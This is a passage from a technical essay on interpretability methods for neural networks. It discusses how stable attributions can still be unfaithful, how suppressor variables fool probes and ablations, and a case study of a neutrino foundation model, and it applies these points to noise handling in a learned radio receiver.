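Repeated measurements can agree and still be wrong. Conti and colleagues point out that an attribution method can reach the highest possible $k$-stability while being completely unfaithful to the model. For example, a method that always returned the same arbitrary numbers would be perfectly stable but unfaithful.

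Less extreme cases occur in practice. Michiels and colleagues ranked genes by their importance to a neural network that detects whether immune cells have received interferon, a signalling protein. They compared two standard methods with their own, which uses prior knowledge of which genes regulate others. All three gave reproducible rankings across five seeds, but theirs ranked the genes at the top of the regulatory network highest, while the standard methods ranked them below genes one to three steps downstream. The rankings differ partly because their method looks for causes in the data, while the standard methods look for inputs that affect the model directly. More seeds would make each ranking more precise but would not reduce the disagreement between them.

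Architecture can also produce agreement that has little to do with what a network has learned. In Afifi's study, the planners without a graph-based encoder agreed most often on which type of constraint mattered most, 95% to 99% of the time. But altering their top-rated input changed the decision only 1.7 times as often as in an untrained copy, compared with 3.5 to 4.2 times for the graph-based planners. Repeating a measurement therefore doesn't replace the controls used for probes, such as comparison with an untrained network.

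A confound in the data can also produce a stable ranking. If loudness rises with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in a dataset, a channel that tracks only loudness could rank first for SNR in every fold, with every probe seed and in every retrained receiver.

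## From a ranked unit to a mechanism

Probes and ablations can disagree about a unit even in a network with only two of them. Suppose the network should output a quantity $s$, and its input also contains an unrelated disturbance $n$. Both have mean 0, and the network computes

$$u_1 = s + n, \qquad u_2 = n, \qquad \text{output} = u_1 - u_2 = s$$

If $s$ has variance 1 and $n$ has variance 4, a linear probe for $s$ on unit 1 reaches an $R^2$ of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. Every probe on unit 2 scores 0, because the unit contains no information about $s$. A probe on both units scores 1. A ranking by probe score would put unit 2 last, making it the first candidate for removal. But setting unit 2 to zero changes the output to $s + n$, which raises the squared error from 0 to 4, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs 0.

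| Measure | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of a probe on the unit alone | 0.2 | 0 |
| Drop in the joint probe's $R^2$ without the unit | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rise in squared error, unit set to zero | 5 | 4 |
| Rise in squared error, unit resampled | 10 | 8 |
| Weight in the readout | 1 | −1 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

Much of the damage from removing unit 2 comes from the readout, which still gives unit 1 its full weight. Refitting the readout lowers that weight to 0.2 and reduces the error from 4 to 0.8. The original error therefore measures how much this trained network depends on unit 2, while the error after refitting measures how much worse the best prediction of $s$ becomes without it.

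Raising $n$ by 1 in the input raises both units by 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Raising unit 2 alone by 1 lowers the output by 1. Su and Zhang's definition applies to the network as a whole, so by that definition this network doesn't use $n$, even though it can't compute $s$ without the unit that carries $n$.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a variable like unit 2 a suppressor. It has no relationship with the target, but it improves predictions by helping to remove a disturbance from another variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the same two-channel example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn against misreading brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, another picks up only the heartbeat, and the best classifier subtracts the second from the first. In another of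 their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal.

For linear models, they replace the weights $w$ with an activation pattern, which is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the output. In the two-unit network this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

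where the matrix contains the variances and covariance of the two units. The pattern correctly shows that only unit 1 contains $s$. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea by fitting a linear model around one example and converting its weights in a similar way.

Most attribution methods assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a classification problem with two correlated inputs, one of them a suppressor. Gradients, ablation and random permutation all give the suppressor a nonzero score, while the activation pattern gives it zero. The permutation score is exactly twice the ablation score, as the resampling score is in the table above.

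In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) blame such confusion on methods developed without defining the problem they solve. They propose a minimum requirement for many purposes, the statistical association property. A method has this property if a significant nonzero score always means that the feature is statistically related to the target. Shapley values, integrated gradients and relevance propagation generally lack it. An ablation test can't reveal this flaw, because removing a suppressor does make predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from what a user needs to know, state it formally, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

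Whether it is a mistake to credit a suppressor depends on the question. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts a loan applicant, who wants to know what would change a model's prediction, with a biologist, who wants to know which genes are related to a disease. An engineer pruning a receiver is in the applicant's position and should keep unit 2, while a researcher looking for where a network represents $s$ is closer to the biologist and should not list it. In a brain study, the researcher adds the classifier, so its weights don't show what the brain uses. In the two-unit network, however, the subtraction is part of the network itself, so the network does depend on unit 2.

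Two tests together can identify a suppressor. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, test whether a feature depends on the stimulus and whether it helps predict the stimulus once all the other features are known. A feature that fails the dependence test but helps with prediction supplies context, as unit 2 does. If a feature depends on the stimulus but adds nothing to the others, the stimulus affects it only through them. These rules suit a simulated receiver, because the researcher sets the SNR. But the second rule assumes that relationships don't vanish by coincidence, and it fails for duplicates. Two channels that separately compute the same noise estimate add nothing to each other, but neither gets its information from the other.

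### Power, directions and shared channels

A receiver could easily contain a suppressor. If the input gain varies at random, a channel that tracks only the gain carries no information about the SNR, but later layers could use it to correct a noise estimate that rises and falls with the gain.

The opposite mistake is to take a channel that tracks total power for one that tracks noise. Four kinds of test signal are enough to distinguish the possibilities:

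| Signal | Signal power | Noise power | Total power | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 dB |
| B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 0 dB |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 dB |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 dB |

A channel that tracks total power responds equally to A and B. One that tracks the SNR responds equally to A and C, and one that tracks noise power responds equally to A and D. A channel that follows none of these patterns may mix several quantities.

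A low score for every channel can also be misleading, because the quantity may lie along a direction that combines many channels. Suppose each of 64 channels contains the standardized SNR plus independent noise of variance 9. Each channel then has an $R^2$ of only 0.10, but their average has an $R^2$ of 0.88. Ablating one channel barely changes the average. To test whether the network uses the shared direction, a researcher can subtract the average of the 64 channels from each of them, which removes the SNR and preserves the differences between channels. The researcher then compares the effect with that of removing a random direction of similar variance. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a similar control, which removes the same number of directions at random, for amnesic probing, a method for language models that removes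 the directions from which a property can be read.

A channel can also serve several functions. If channel 20 carries both the noise level and the phase of the radio channel, the damage from ablating it may come mostly from losing the phase. Resampled ablation can separate the two effects. If replacing channel 20's map with one from another signal at the same SNR raises the loss by 0.20, and replacing it with one from a signal at any SNR raises the loss by 0.25, only 0.05 of the increase comes from the wrong noise level.

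### A neutrino model with unused physics

A quantity can be readable by all these checks and still have no effect on the output. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, found a clear case in PolarBERT. This transformer reconstructs the direction of neutrinos from light pulses recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. It condenses each event into 256 numbers, which are the only input to a small output network called the direction head. No connection bypasses an intervention on these numbers, whereas DeepRx's skip connection bypasses B1-PRE.

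The units in this study were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite the 256 numbers as a combination of a few patterns. It had 1,024 patterns and used an average of 16 per event. Little was lost in the rewriting, since replacing the 256 numbers with the autoencoder's version moved the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° for mean ablation.

The researchers used a million simulated events, with separate sets for training the autoencoder, finding candidate features, validating them and intervening. One target was event quality. The researchers called an event clean if few of its pulses had an auxiliary flag, which marks pulses that are more likely to be sensor noise. They scored each feature by AUROC, the probability that a random event of the right type activates the feature more than a random event of the contrasting type, so a score of 0.5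 is chance. They then repeated the test on events matched for total charge, number of pulses and direction.

The best feature separated bright, clean events from dim events dominated by auxiliary pulses with an AUROC of 0.91, and 0.79 after matching. Other candidates failed, including one with a matched AUROC of only 0.51 even though clean events were 15 times as common among its top 1% of activations as in the whole sample. Brightness was a confound, much like total power in a receiver, because clean events tend to be brighter. Even among clean events, the best feature distinguished bright from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues labelled it "bright-clean" rather than "clean".

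The direction head hardly used any of this. Zeroing the bright-clean feature raised the average angular error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated features that were active equally often. Removing a family of 194 features that declined with the share of auxiliary pulses changed the error by −0.02°. This null result held in three of four independently trained autoencoders. In the fourth, the removal had an effect of about 10° because the family included a feature needed to reconstruct the 256 numbers properly. Individual predictions can move without changing the average error, but writing clean-event values into auxiliary-dominated events also left the predicted directions unchanged.

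One feature mattered to the direction head even though it had failed validation. Its average activation rose with brightness, but it barely separated bright events from dim ones (AUROC 0.53). Zeroing it raised the angular error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. Moving it in either direction from its natural value also increased the error, so the direction head wasn't treating higher values as more brightness. The feature seems to help keep the whole set of 256 numbers in a normal range. Zeroing alone would have made it look like a brightness unit that the network uses.

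The researchers then trained a second output, the uncertainty head, on the same frozen 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction head's error, expressed as $\log(1 + \text{error in degrees})$. This head relied heavily on the bright-clean feature. Zeroing the feature raised the prediction by 0.31, which multiplies one plus the predicted error by 1.36. Removing the clean family raised it by 0.78, a factor of 2.2, while removing a family of auxiliary features lowered it by 0.085. All three effects had the expected sign, were larger than those of matched controls and appeared with all four autoencoders.

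The uncertainty head was also useful for selecting events. The median error was 51.3° over all events, 20.2° over the brightest 20%, and 3.2° over the 20% with the lowest predicted error.

Predicting a direction without an error estimate resembles making a hard decision in binary signalling, so the direction head can plausibly ignore event quality. The information about event quality probably remained from earlier training, which included predicting total charge. A linear probe recovered total charge with an $R^2$ of 0.997 before fine-tuning for direction and 0.960 afterwards.

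The uncertainty head shows that another output can use the features, but the researchers added it themselves, so it isn't evidence that the original model used them. It mainly serves as a positive control. The same interventions that did nothing to one output strongly affected another, so the null result for direction can't be due to interventions too weak to have an effect. Anyone claiming that a unit is unused therefore has to specify the output. In DeepRx, a channel might be irrelevant to the soft bits and still be useful to an added output that predicts whether decoding will fail.

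A similar result appears outside neutrino physics. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks a language model's features both by their alignment with a probe's weights and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on that choice.

### What an account of noise handling would contain

Showing that the soft bits depend on a noise estimate in channel 20 would still leave open how the network makes the estimate and what later layers do with it. Here is one mechanism that a receiver could contain, simplified to real numbers:

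1. **Filter.** A convolution subtracts each raw channel estimate from its neighbour. If the radio channel is the same at both positions and the noise in each estimate has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference $z$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$.
2. **Rectification.** Two channels with opposite weights pass through ReLUs, and the next layer adds them. Since $R(z) + R(-z) = |z|$, the sign disappears.
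3. **Pooling.** Later filters average $|z|$ over many positions. For Gaussian noise, the result is close to $m = 2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$.
4. **Application.** The correct soft bit in binary signalling is $2y/\sigma^2$, or $8y/(\pi m^2)$ in terms of $m$. Later weights have to shrink the soft bits as $m$ grows.

The last step would probably be the hardest to find, because a ReLU network can't divide exactly. It has to approximate division with many straight pieces, which may involve many units.

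Several predictions follow from the proposal but not from the probe scores. Doubling the noise amplitude should double $m$. Adding the same constant to every channel estimate should leave $m$ unchanged, although it changes the total power. Shuffling the values of $|z|$ before a uniform average should have no effect, while shuffling the channel estimates before the filter should raise $m$ if the radio channel varies across the grid. Inserting $m$ from a cleaner signal should increase the magnitudes of the soft bits without changing their signs.

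The most revealing prediction is that fast motion will raise the network's noise estimate. When a user moves fast, neighbouring channel estimates differ even without noise. If they differ by 0.2 everywhere, then $m = 0.2$, the same value as for noise with $\sigma = 0.18$. With a signal power of 1, a noiseless signal would look like one at 15 dB, and the receiver should be less confident than it needs to be. A mechanism based on total power doesn't predict this error. If the error didn't occur, either this version of the mechanism would be wrong or the network would correct for motion in a way the account had left out.

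An account of a mechanism also has to describe how its parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that hold a planned movement in mind for a short delay. Silencing a motor area in one hemisphere disturbed its activity, which quickly recovered. After silencing in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. The two sides were therefore partly redundant, and either could restore the other. If two groups of channels in a receiver both estimate the noise, ablating each group alone and then both together, while measuring $m$ in a later layer, would reveal a similar arrangement.

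*Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) provides part of such an account. It presents evidence that the early blocks of a denoising U-Net separate noise and signal into different channels, and that later blocks suppress the noise channels. This describes roles and their order, but doesn't specify the filters that separate noise from signal. Also, a channel can contain noise without measuring the noise level in the way that unit 2 measures $n$.

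*The Neural Echo* (2026) shows how to write everything a bias-free denoiser does to one input as a sequence of matrices, one for each convolution and one for each ReLU. Comparing the ReLU matrices for the same signal at 5 dB and 15 dB would show which ReLUs the extra noise switches on or off, but not which of those changes matter.

Visual inspection alone is weaker evidence. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares two reduced versions of an image classifier, one of which is proven to withstand certain changes to the input. In a picture of a bird with noise in the lower part, three first-layer filters responded negatively to the noisy region, while a fourth, present only in the provably robust version, responded positively. The suggestion that this fourth filter helps stabilize the signal is reasonable, but it may simply detect fine texture. Blurring or replacing the noise while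 holding the other filters fixed would help decide between these explanations.

Even a complete description of the computation may not connect it to radio engineering. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish understanding a model's structure from relating that structure to knowledge of the field. They note that inspecting convolutional filters often gives qualitative results that are hard to relate to physical features. The mechanism above is easy to connect to radio engineering, because averaging the differences between neighbouring estimates is a recognizable way to estimate noise.

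The right level of description is also uncertain at the start. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed much the same through training while the components that carried it out changed. A retrained receiver might likewise subtract neighbouring estimates, but in different channels. If so, the account should describe the subtraction and give the channel numbers only as details of one trained network.

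### From candidates to hypotheses

The best argument for starting with a ranking is that tracing filters and testing combinations of channels take far more work than ranking channels. B1-PRE has 41,664 possible groups of three channels, but a shortlist of ten has only 120. The ranking needn't be perfect, since later tests can reject a bad candidate. Leaving a good candidate off the shortlist is a more serious problem. A probe ranking would leave out unit 2 in the two-unit network, so it makes sense to add the channels whose ablation does the most damage, whatever their probe scores.

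In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) support this use of intuitive methods as a source of ideas, but argue that the field too often stops there. In one of their examples, a neuron responds to images of random noise, but a method that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain gray square. Someone looking for noise units by their preferred inputs could therefore dismiss this neuron.

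They show how to turn a vague claim about selective neurons into a testable one in four steps. Adapted to a receiver, the steps might be:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Channel 20 is central to how the receiver handles noise. | No particular result would contradict it. |
| Weak | A probe can read the SNR from channel 20. | It may be true of an untrained channel too. |
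| Average | Ablating channel 20 raises the loss. | The channel may matter for another reason. |
| Strong | Inserting channel 20's map from a signal 10 dB cleaner produces at least half the rise in confidence that the cleaner signal would, beyond what a map from another signal at the original SNR produces. | A failure could mean that the estimate is spread over several channels. |

The strong version should be tested against a specific alternative, so that a failure is also informative. The alternative here is that the network uses a combination of channels. If so, inserting the values along that combined direction should raise the confidence much more than inserting them in channel 20 alone. Leavitt and Morcos propose a similar comparison, in which removing a combined direction must do more damage than removing single neurons. That test favors the combined direction if it also accounts for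 more of the layer's total variance, because removing it then changes the activations more. The interventions on channel 20 and on the combined direction should therefore change the activations by the same amount, and changes of that size along random directions should serve as the baseline for both.
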